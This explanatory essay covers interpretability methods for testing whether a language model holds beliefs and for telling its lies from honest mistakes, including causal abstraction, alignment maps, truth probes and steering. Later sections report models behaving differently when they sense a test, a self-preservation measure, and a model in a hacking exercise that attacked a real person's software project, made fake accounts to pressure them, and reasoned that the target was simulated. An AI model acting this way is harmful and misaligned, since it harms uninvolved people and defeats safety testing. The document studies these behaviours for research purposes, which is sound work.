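An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The sum h₁ + h₂ is the absolute difference between the inputs in the first pair, and h₃ + h₄ is the absolute difference between those in the second. The network takes the gap between these two differences and subtracts 99 per cent of their total. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is positive only if one pair matches and the other does not.

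The circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network. E₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, and is 1 when the two units are equal. E₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C corresponds to y. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. The table shows some runs. The *base* is the input whose run we alter, and the *source* is the input that supplies the new activations.

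| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | Circuit's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,0,0,0), no patch | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| h₁ and h₂ patched from (1,1,0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| h₃ and h₄ patched from (0,0,0,1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| h₁ alone patched from (0,1,0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | no |

In the base input, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is "no". The first patch copies in hidden-unit values from an input whose first pair matches. In the circuit, this sets E₁ to 1, and since E₂ is already 1, C becomes 1. The network also changes its answer to "yes". The second patch makes the second pair count as different, so neither pair matches, and the network and the circuit agree again.

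The last row shows a test of a wrong alignment, which identifies E₁ with h₁ alone. In both the base and the source, x₁ and x₂ differ, so swapping E₁ should not change the answer. But h₁ is active only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and in the source x₂ is larger. Patching in the source's value of h₁ therefore removes the only signal that x₁ and x₂ differ, and the answer wrongly changes.

### Scoring an alignment

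Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers measure *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patching experiments in which the network gives the output that the simpler model predicts. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source. If we patch h₁ and h₂ together, all 256 results match the circuit's predictions, an accuracy of 100 per cent. If we patch h₁ alone, 176 match, or 69 per cent.

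A score of 69 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no answers right. The score also depends on which inputs are tested. If the researchers used only inputs in which x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ would always be 0, and an alignment that is wrong in general would be correct for those inputs and score 100 per cent. At the extreme, as Geiger and colleagues note, patching each input with activations from itself reduces the measure to the ordinary accuracy of the network's answers, which does not test the network's internal variables.

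Interchange intervention accuracy also compares only outputs, whereas the definition of causal abstraction requires every variable to match. In the toy model of a lie, a patch on B might produce the predicted assertion but the wrong value of I. An experimenter who has also proposed activations for I can check the value of I separately.

### Learning which directions to patch

The thirteen-variable network was designed so that E₁ had its own pair of units. In trained networks, variables seldom correspond so neatly to particular units. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on the same task could not find any sets of neurons that played the roles of E₁ and E₂. The researchers did find suitable variables after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable was a combination of many neurons.

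A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows why rotation matters. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden units store the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. The input (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94), and the input (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34). Suppose we want to take the first input from a run on (1, 0) and put it into a run on (0, 1). The network should then behave as if it had received (1, 1) and output 1. Patching the first hidden unit gives (0.94, 0.94), which does not correspond to any possible input, and the network outputs 0. The correct procedure has three steps:

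1. Rotate both sets of activations back by 20 degrees, which recovers (0, 1) and (1, 0).
2. Replace the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate the result forward again, to (1.28, 0.60), and let the network continue.

The output is now 1, as it should be. Researchers call this a *distributed* interchange intervention.

Here we knew the angle in advance, but *distributed alignment search* learns it. The researchers first write down the simpler model and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of its variables. They then generate many experiments, each with a base, one or more sources and a choice of variables to swap, and use the simpler model to compute the output each swap should produce. Starting from some rotation, they carry out the swaps in the network and adjust the rotation step by step to make the predicted outputs more probable,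 while keeping the network's weights fixed. Finally, they measure interchange intervention accuracy on experiments that the search has not used.

To look for B in this way, researchers would need pairs of conversations for which the toy model predicts what the network will assert after B is swapped. They would then search for directions in the network's activations that produce the predicted assertions when swapped. If the search succeeds, they may have found the network's estimate of the truth, or they may have given the search so much freedom that it would have succeeded with any toy model.

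### A second circuit for the same system

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit that gives the same answers but uses different variables:

D₁ = eq(x₁, x₂), D₂ = eq(eq(x₁, x₂), eq(x₃, x₄)), C = D₂.

The second circuit computes D₂ from all four inputs in a single step. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it, and no variable records whether the second pair matches. The circuit therefore does not appear to compare each pair separately and then compare the results.

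Even so, an invertible map turns one circuit into the other. Let E₁ = D₁ and E₂ = eq(D₁, D₂). For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), both D₁ and D₂ are 0, so E₂ is 1, which is right because the second pair matches. The map gives the right values for every other input too. Interventions can also be translated, although less simply. Setting E₁ to 1 in the first circuit corresponds to fixing D₁ at 1 in the second and replacing the equation for D₂ with eq(x₃, x₄), so that D₂ ignores the first pair. If we allow interventions of this kind, the first circuit is an exact abstraction of the second.

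Many people will feel that this is cheating, because setting D₁ alone has no effect on the answer, and the supposed intervention on E₁ works only because it also rewrites D₂. A map with the same freedom could make an accusation of deception harder to support. Suppose a network's estimate of the truth has no influence on what it asserts. If "setting B" may include rewriting how the assertion is computed, the network can still count as asserting what it believes.

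Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless think that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense. The translated interventions give complete control over the system in terms of E₁ and E₂, and one can set either variable without changing the other. If causation is only a matter of what happens under interventions, it is hard to say what more implementation would require. They think the problem may be that the first circuit explains the second poorly.

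### Matching any network to any algorithm

The problem is an old one. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a naive definition, it is far too easy for a physical system to count as carrying out a computation. A common reply was that the system must also have the right causal structure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for neural networks this reply fails if there is no limit on the alignment map. They make five assumptions:

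- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
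- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some invertible map. The abstraction holds for all interventions that patch in values obtained from actual inputs or from earlier patches.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and store it in its own coordinate. The remaining coordinates keep the rest of the information. A patch then creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces by itself. The map can send this combination to any unused pattern of activations, so the proof uses one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough patterns, because uncountably many produce each output and the patches need only countably many.

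In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses the network as a lookup table for outputs. Patching with such a map reveals nothing beyond what the network's behaviour already showed, because every algorithm that gives the right answers passes. If one causal model attributes an assertion to belief and another attributes it to an incentive, and both fit all the network's outputs, both will pass every such patching test.

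The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, with random weights. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. A more important limit is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others.

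Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using a reversible neural network in place of a rotation. One task was to complete sentences about two people. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm records in one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training.

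With the flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which could not do the task, so the ability to answer correctly must have come from the map. A high score therefore does not show that the network can do the task, let alone how it does it. This result goes beyond the theorem, whose last assumption does not hold for these models.

Simpler maps, however, worked only later in training. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, from random weights onwards. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close to one only when training was complete. This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to read, and that the complexity of the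 map needed is informative.

### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, because a rotation cannot assign an arbitrary answer to each input.

Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence that restricting the maps to linear ones helps, using networks whose algorithms they knew. Let P, Q and R stand for whether each of three pairs matches. Then "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always has the same truth value as "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the intermediate steps of the first formula and another to store those of the second. With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored perfectly from the second layer on, while the other algorithm scored about 75 per cent in the first network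 and 65 per cent in the second. With non-linear maps, these differences almost vanished.

But this test favoured linear maps, because the training had assigned each intermediate step to particular neurons, which is the easiest arrangement for a linear map to recover. The test could not show whether a linear map would miss a variable that a network stores in another way.

Whether networks store variables in other ways is an open question. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring observation that high-level concepts behave approximately like linear directions. Linear storage would make sense because later layers can easily use information in that form. However, researchers have found small recurrent networks that store a sequence in onion-like layers, where a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its magnitude encodes the position. Geiger, Harding and Icard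 knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But they say that a growing body of work on these models assumes linear maps from the start, so the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence.

If a network stored its estimate of the truth non-linearly, a linear search could miss it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the network had no such estimate. They could also wrongly conclude that a network had one. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even a linear map scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

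The same dispute arose over probes, which are small models trained to read a property off another model's activations. A powerful probe may learn the property for itself, while a weak one may miss information that is there. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes but never settled on a principled one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled choice for alignment maps either. They find linear maps intuitively right for the sentence task, because the linear score rises with the model's performance during training, but say they cannot justify this intuition.

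Restricting the allowed maps serves the same purpose as the naturalness condition on apt models, which excludes contrivances like the map in the proof. But the theorem also implies that contrived maps pass all the same intervention tests as other maps, so researchers need grounds beyond the results of interventions to decide which maps are too contrived.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard offer such a reason. People usually want to know what a system will do in situations they have not yet observed, or after more training, and hardly ever want only to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose we explain a child's success at the pairs task with shapes and faces by saying that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. She should then also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the explanation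 was wrong or too general. Likewise, an alignment is a good explanation if it still predicts the network's behaviour on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

Sutter and colleagues' data support this. Their main experiment with sentences used new sentences for the test, but the names in them could also have appeared in training. When they tested with entirely different names, the flexible map failed on the model with random weights but still scored perfectly on the fully trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, which the original test could not do.

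The thirteen-variable network shows that how well a circuit matches a network can depend heavily on which new cases are tested. The network matches the circuit perfectly when all its inputs are 0 or 1. For the input (200, 0, 1, 0), the answer should be "yes", because the pairs agree in that both contain unequal values. But the differences within the pairs are 200 and 1, which gives y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers "no". It gives the wrong answer whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other and neither is zero. Whether this counts against the circuit depends on whether anyone cares about such inputs.

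The requirement is harder to justify for accusations of deception. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that if the aim were to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more one could ask for than an abstraction under some map. An accusation concerns one assertion on one occasion, which is close to the case they set aside. One reply is that a belief does more than cause a single sentence. If the network rated the claim false, the same state should appear when someone rephrases the question or asks it to act on the claim. Testing an alignment on these other cases is then part of testing whether the variable is a belief. But deciding which other cases matter requires an account of belief as well as of causation.

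Requiring a perfect fit also makes it difficult to describe a network as misrepresenting its input. Suppose a network answers the pairs task wrongly for one input because an unequal pair puts its hidden units into the state that normally goes with an equal pair. The natural description is that the network misrepresents the pair as equal. The original circuit allows this description but does not fit the network exactly. A modified circuit, in which E₂ has a built-in exception for that input, fits exactly, but judged against that circuit, the network made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation seems to require preferring some abstractions to others that may be more accurate.

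We can say that a network believed something false only if B can be "true" when the claim is false. A sufficiently flexible alignment could remove every false belief by redefining what B represents. Researchers who want to distinguish lies from honest mistakes therefore have to accept a simpler variable that fits slightly less well, and defend that choice on grounds such as simplicity or better prediction.

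### Certifying agreement between rival models

Restricting the map and testing it on new cases may still leave several candidates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for one given pair of models the alignment map is not unique. Researchers could keep patching at random and hope that the wrong candidates fail. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose a more systematic procedure:

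1. List all the candidate models that fit the observations so far.
2. Find an intervention on which at least two of them disagree.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted wrongly.
4. Repeat until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the survivors.

The cost measures how far an intervention departs from what actually happened. If the true model was on the list, every model left at the end agrees with the real system about every permitted intervention up to the cost limit, including those nobody carried out. The researchers may still not know which of these models is the true one, but their predictions within that limit don't depend on knowing.

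They tested this on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit determines whether the left or the right one matters, and the network has to determine whether that digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to use the colour, which more images of the same kind would not have exposed. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers therefore differed from the shape-based answer 26 per cent of the time.

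The main experiment applied the procedure to 18 networks built with a known internal layout, using 10 images for each network. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. Choosing edits at random, with the same stopping rule, took about eight times as many. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, the guarantee held on every permitted intervention, to within a small tolerance.

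The guarantee can fail without warning if the true model is missing from the list. In three of the networks, the part that chose between left and right received the first digit through a separate channel, but in every candidate model it relied on one particular unit. Changing that unit had no effect. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about this change, so the procedure found no disagreement to investigate and never tested it. When the researchers allowed direct changes to the unit and set the cost limit at its higher level, 97 per cent of the runs ended with a worthless certificate. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions exposed 69 per cent of these.

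An investigation of deception could go wrong in the same way. If the developer's model and the accuser's model both place the same candidate for B on the causal path to the assertion, they may predict the same result for every patch on it and both be wrong. The investigators should include some patches for which the two models predict the same result, and at least one candidate model in which B has no effect on the assertion.

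Researchers using this method still need to restrict the alignment map. Each of these networks had a single unit for its reading of each digit, so the researchers knew where to intervene. Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that for variables spread across many neurons, they would first have to learn an alignment. The certificate would then cover only interventions defined by that alignment, and if the map were flexible enough to compute the algorithm itself, agreement would again show very little.

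## Experiments on belief variables

Every test so far has begun with a proposal that certain activations play the role of B, the network's estimate of whether a claim is true. To defend such a proposal, researchers need an account of what a belief does. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) offer four requirements that a representation in a language model must meet to count as belief-like.

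### Four requirements

We can often work out what people believe from the bets they accept. Someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P more likely. This doesn't work for a language model, which can't collect its winnings and might not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the network for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with some degree of confidence. They ask four things of the tags:

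- *Accuracy*: the tags are mostly right about claims that the network ought to know.
- *Coherence*: the tags fit together logically and survive rephrasing. If "Paris is in France" gets the tag "true", "Paris is not in France" should get "false".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the tags works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the network relies on the tags, in the way one relies on beliefs, to determine what it writes.

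All four requirements come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on settled and easy questions, which leaves room for false beliefs, including those that honest mistakes depend on. Similarly, someone learning an unknown language from its speakers has to assume that the speakers can tell whether it is raining, but can find out later where they are wrong about economics.

Researchers can check the first three requirements (accuracy, coherence and uniformity) by reading activations for many sentences and comparing the results. Use is a causal claim, so they can't check it this way. A tag could meet the first three requirements even if no later part of the network responded to it, in which case it would not influence any assertion.

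Herrmann and Levinstein use an example to show how to test whether a network uses its internal tags marking sentences as true or false. A user is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the network recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the network then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the tag.

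The prediction assumes that the network is trying to help. A network that wanted the user to get wet might recommend the newspaper at first and switch to the umbrella after the change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, so predicting the effect of a change in belief requires knowing the aim. They add that nobody yet has a good overall picture of how a language model produces its output, so use is the hardest of the four criteria to test thoroughly.

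### Why reading activations can mislead

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations, and the probes were right most of the time. But the sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". On a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

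A probe that ignored the word "not" would produce roughly these results. If it were right about 85 per cent of plain sentences because it detected whether the things mentioned usually go together, it would be wrong about 85 per cent of the negated versions and score 50 per cent on an equal mixture. The original probes detected something that usually matched the truth in the sentences they were trained on but not in the new ones.

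Researchers can easily add negations to a dataset to separate truth from negation, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can only test a probe's accuracy on claims whose truth they know, and most of these claims are also easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners. A probe for either property would score about as well as a probe for truth.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried relying mainly on coherence instead, which doesn't require researchers to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of tags should mark exactly one of "even" and "odd" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was fragile under negation too. They argue that coherence alone is too weak, because other sets of claims, such as what most Westerners believe, can also be roughly coherent.

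Intervention can't solve this problem by itself either. Suppose a network has a tag for "most people believe this" and relies on it to answer factual questions. Changing the tag will change the answers just as changing a tag for truth would. To tell the two apart, researchers need claims that are true but widely disbelieved, and a task where the two tags would lead to different behaviour. They therefore have to test whether the network uses a tag together with the other requirements.

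### Switching a truth value

An early successful intervention on a network's representation of the world used the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board. A probe could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When they changed the activations so that the probe read a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that position. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model could not have been recalling games from its training. Their probe was non-linear, but Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that a linear probe worked if each piece was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

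Othello makes the results of such a test unusually easy to interpret. The moves played determine the board, which determines the legal next moves, and the network has only one task. Researchers who change a piece in the network's representation of the board therefore know exactly how its output should change. Few claims that a chatbot might lie about have such definite consequences.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compared a language model's average activations on true and false statements to find directions that separate the two. Marks and Tegmark asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and measured the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They then shifted the activations from the true side to the false side, or the reverse, and measured the probabilities again. These interventions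 could make the model treat true statements as false and false ones as true.

This is better evidence for a candidate B than any probe result, because it shows that something in the network responds to the direction. But the network's task is to judge the statement, so the direction might represent the answer it is about to give rather than its estimate of whether the statement is true. One could check by instructing the network to write "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones. Pushing the activations along the direction towards "true" should then make "False" more likely if the direction represents the estimate, and "True" more likely if it represents the planned answer.

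Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction separating true from false could differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced much of the difference to two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the other reverses for negated statements. A search restricted to positive statements can easily return a mixture of the two. Intervening along that mixture would move negated statements partly the wrong way, even though the network has a direction that works for both kinds of statement.

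### What a character believes

A network can also represent a belief that it does not share. To answer a question about a story, it may have to track what a character named Carla thinks is in a cup. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how three open language models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters do this.

In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The network is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. If a question is about something the character could not have seen, the correct answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues proposed a causal model with two steps. The network first identifies which drink the question refers to and records only its place in the story, here "second". It later uses this record to look up the drink.

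To test this, they wrote a second version of each story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with different drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea. They ran the network on both versions and copied activations at the final position, just before the answer, from the second run into the first. The text at that position was identical in the two runs. These are the results for the model with 70 billion parameters:

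| Where they copied the activations | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| No copying | coffee |
| Any layer from 34 to 52 | beer |
| Layers after 56 | tea |

The answer "beer" is the most informative result. The causal model predicts it if the copied activations mean "the first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. A patch that only damaged the network, or that copied over a finished answer, would not produce "beer", which is wrong for the original story and doesn't appear in the second. Activations copied after layer 56 carry "tea" instead, because the network has already looked up the drink by then.

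Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the network answered correctly beforehand, so the study provides a good deal of evidence about how these networks succeed at the task but little about how they fail. The later patch had the predicted effect in every case, and the earlier patch did so consistently. The results also held when Prakash and colleagues patched only a selected part of the activations, which makes it less likely that unrelated content was responsible.

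It is less clear that the patched variable represents a belief. Carla filled the cup herself, so her belief is correct, and a network could use the same two steps to answer the simpler question of what the cup contains. Every character in these stories has either a true belief about a drink or no belief about it. Belief plays a more distinctive role in another experiment, in which the story specifies whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues report that the network then creates another record, of who can see whom, and uses it to work out what the observer knows.

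In a case of alleged deception, such a representation would be part of the network's model of its listener. To lie to Carla about the cup, the network would need to represent both what the cup contains and what Carla thinks it contains, and be able to change one without the other. Finding its representation of Carla's belief would not show what the network itself takes to be true.

### Whether the network itself believes anything

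A representation of truth that meets all four requirements might still not be a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that minds contain many representations that aren't beliefs. If I imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant when I'm not, I haven't made a mistake, but I have if I believe it. On their view, a state is a belief only if truth is its *standard of correctness*, meaning that the state is defective if it is false.

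Hofweber and colleagues apply this to a network that has only learned to predict text. Its internal states are supposed to help with prediction. If a simplified and partly false picture of the world made the text easiest to predict, that picture would be doing what it should. Its falsehood would not be a defect, so it would not consist of beliefs. Further training can change this, for instance if people reward the network for truthful answers. Truth may then become a standard for the network's states, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states can become beliefs.

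Herrmann and Levinstein reject the similar-sounding argument that a network can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. They think this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth because doing so is useful. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, since they grant for the sake of argument that networks represent the world. The disagreement is about whether a state needs the right purpose to be a belief, or only needs to play the right role in the system.

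Interventions can help show what a state does in a network, but not what its purpose is. If two networks had identical weights but had been trained differently, every patch would have the same effect in both. Yet Hofweber and colleagues' view seems to allow that only one of them has beliefs. What a state does matters more than its purpose when deciding why a network made an assertion. If an estimate controls what the network says, researchers could use it to tell a lie from a mistake, whether or not it counts as a belief. Someone who wants to blame the network may need the stronger notion of belief, which also depends on the state's purpose.

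Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict its behaviour. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. If researchers search for B and find no candidate, the network may still have had the belief, but they have no variable to patch.

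### Steering a network's estimate that it is being tested

A network's representation of whether it is being tested concerns its own situation, so that representation is a better candidate for the network's own belief than one about a character in a story. The representation also matters in practice, because a network that behaves well only when tested would make safety tests unreliable.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a representation in six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest ordinary use or a test, for example "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction v. A new prompt's score is its position along v, where high scores suggest ordinary use and low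 scores suggest a test.

They tested the probe on real conversations and on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say something false. They measured the probability that the probe correctly ranks two prompts, one of each kind, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, and random directions did not. The networks therefore distinguish the two kinds of prompt in a way that carries over from the 16 pairs. But a probe that scores 0.7 gets three comparisons in ten wrong, so it is weak evidence of what a network believed on one occasion.

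The networks rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model rated their replies to 1,000 MASK questions from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of it), and at least 93.9 per cent of each network's replies received a 0. The probe also did poorly at predicting which replies would receive higher ratings. The rank correlation between its scores and the ratings never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six networks the highest correlation was lower than the highest obtained with random directions.

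Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the networks along v towards the test side. The average rating rose by about 1.5 points in the smaller Qwen model, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger Olmo model. In the larger Qwen model the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty replies. So steering along v could change the networks' output, even though natural variation along v barely predicted it.

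These findings are compatible. The added vector could be as long as an average activation, so steering may have changed the activations much more than switching between ordinary prompts does. The steering result therefore doesn't show that v contributed to the few unsteered replies that mentioned tests.

It also doesn't show that v represents a belief about being tested. Only one prompt in each pair used to find v mentions evaluation, so the prompts also differ in subject, and steering along v might simply make evaluation a more likely topic. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised test awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. When different interventions have the same effect, we can't tell from the effect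 which underlying state was responsible. Steering experiments need comparison vectors of the same length, including random vectors and vectors for neighbouring concepts.

A test of belief should also examine the network's behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Removing the direction for test awareness left the paper's measure of self-preservation nearly unchanged. Steering towards awareness reduced the measure from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, while the share of replies with words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent.

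The network seldom showed test awareness to begin with, so the first half of this experiment alone does not show that awareness had no effect on its behaviour. Removing a state that is already absent changes nothing, just as setting ML to 0 changes nothing when nobody has dropped a match. The two halves together fit a causal model in which awareness reduces self-preservation but was usually absent. They also fit a model in which the added vector disrupted the behaviour in some other way, which the rise in awareness words doesn't rule out.

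Heidari and colleagues examined the two Olmo models at four stages of training, beginning with one at which the models had only learned to predict text. At that first stage, the models' internal representations already distinguished tests from ordinary use, and steering already had some effect. Fine-tuning changed the direction that represents this distinction, then left it almost fixed. Researchers could therefore find and steer this representation in a first-stage model, which may have no beliefs on Hofweber and colleagues' account.

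### Changing the belief through the prompt

Most people can't edit the activations of the most capable models, but they can change what those models read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, did this to investigate an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to insert malicious code into the software project of a real person unconnected to the exercise, and it created fake accounts to pressure that person. It described such people as "personas". When the incident became public, the Institute's researchers were unsure to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

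In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode without internet access. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits, each suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times for each number of edits tested, while another system invented realistic responses to its actions. In separate runs, they asked the model about the target instead of letting it continue.

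After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued to attack or prepare to attack at the same rate, and with all 16 edits it did so in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", this fell to 3 of 25 runs. The model was therefore not ignoring the summary altogether, since an instruction there had a large effect on its behavior, even though the information about the target had none.

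The main result does not establish that the model knew it was attacking a real person and did so anyway. Let R be 1 if the network rates the target as a real, uninvolved person, and 0 otherwise. The edits were meant to set R to 1, but the researchers observed only the model's answers, its visible reasoning and its actions. At least four explanations fit the result. Under the first three, the attack would have stopped if R had stayed at 1.

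| Explanation | R when asked | R during the task | If researchers held R at 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeated the summary when asked | 0 | 0 | Attack stops |
| The question made the model consider the evidence | 1 | 0 | Attack stops |
| R changed but did not last | 1 | 1, then 0 | Attack stops |
| R had no influence on the attack | 1 | 1 | Attack continues |

In the first three cases, the intervention failed to set the belief or to keep it set. In the fourth, it set the belief, but the belief had no effect on behaviour. Changing a prompt is only a soft intervention, so when the behaviour stays the same, the experiment can't show which causal link failed. Holding R at 1 with a patch at every step would distinguish the fourth case from the others, if someone had found activations that play the role of R.

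Järviniemi and colleagues have some evidence for the third explanation. In the runs with all 16 edits, they asked Mythos 5 about the target after every turn. The further it got in the task, the more often it answered that the target was simulated, although nothing it had learned supported this. They also identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all for the conclusion that the target was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files.

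They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If so, the causal model needs an arrow from the plan to R, since the AI's existing plan to attack led it to conclude that the target was simulated. The belief would then resemble the barometer needle, which moves before the storm without causing it. But once the plan had produced the belief, the belief could also help keep the attack going. The transcripts can't settle this, because they would look much the same either way.

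Changing a prompt can also affect more than the intended belief. Opus 5.5, a later model, never attacked in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. Editing the prompt to stress that a victim is real could make the model more suspicious that it is being tested, and it might stop for that reason.

The wording of the questions mattered too. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often said yes under conditions in which they also attacked. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch. Answering a question is also behaviour with its own causes, so researchers can't simply treat the answer as a reading of R.

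### Beliefs that change with the context

Smith and colleagues object more generally that a language model's beliefs depend on context far more than those of humans or animals, and that describing a situation to a model can easily prompt it to play a role. Researchers who establish a belief in one conversation therefore can't assume that it persists in another. If a model contradicts its earlier statement, it may be lying, playing a role or honestly reporting a new belief.

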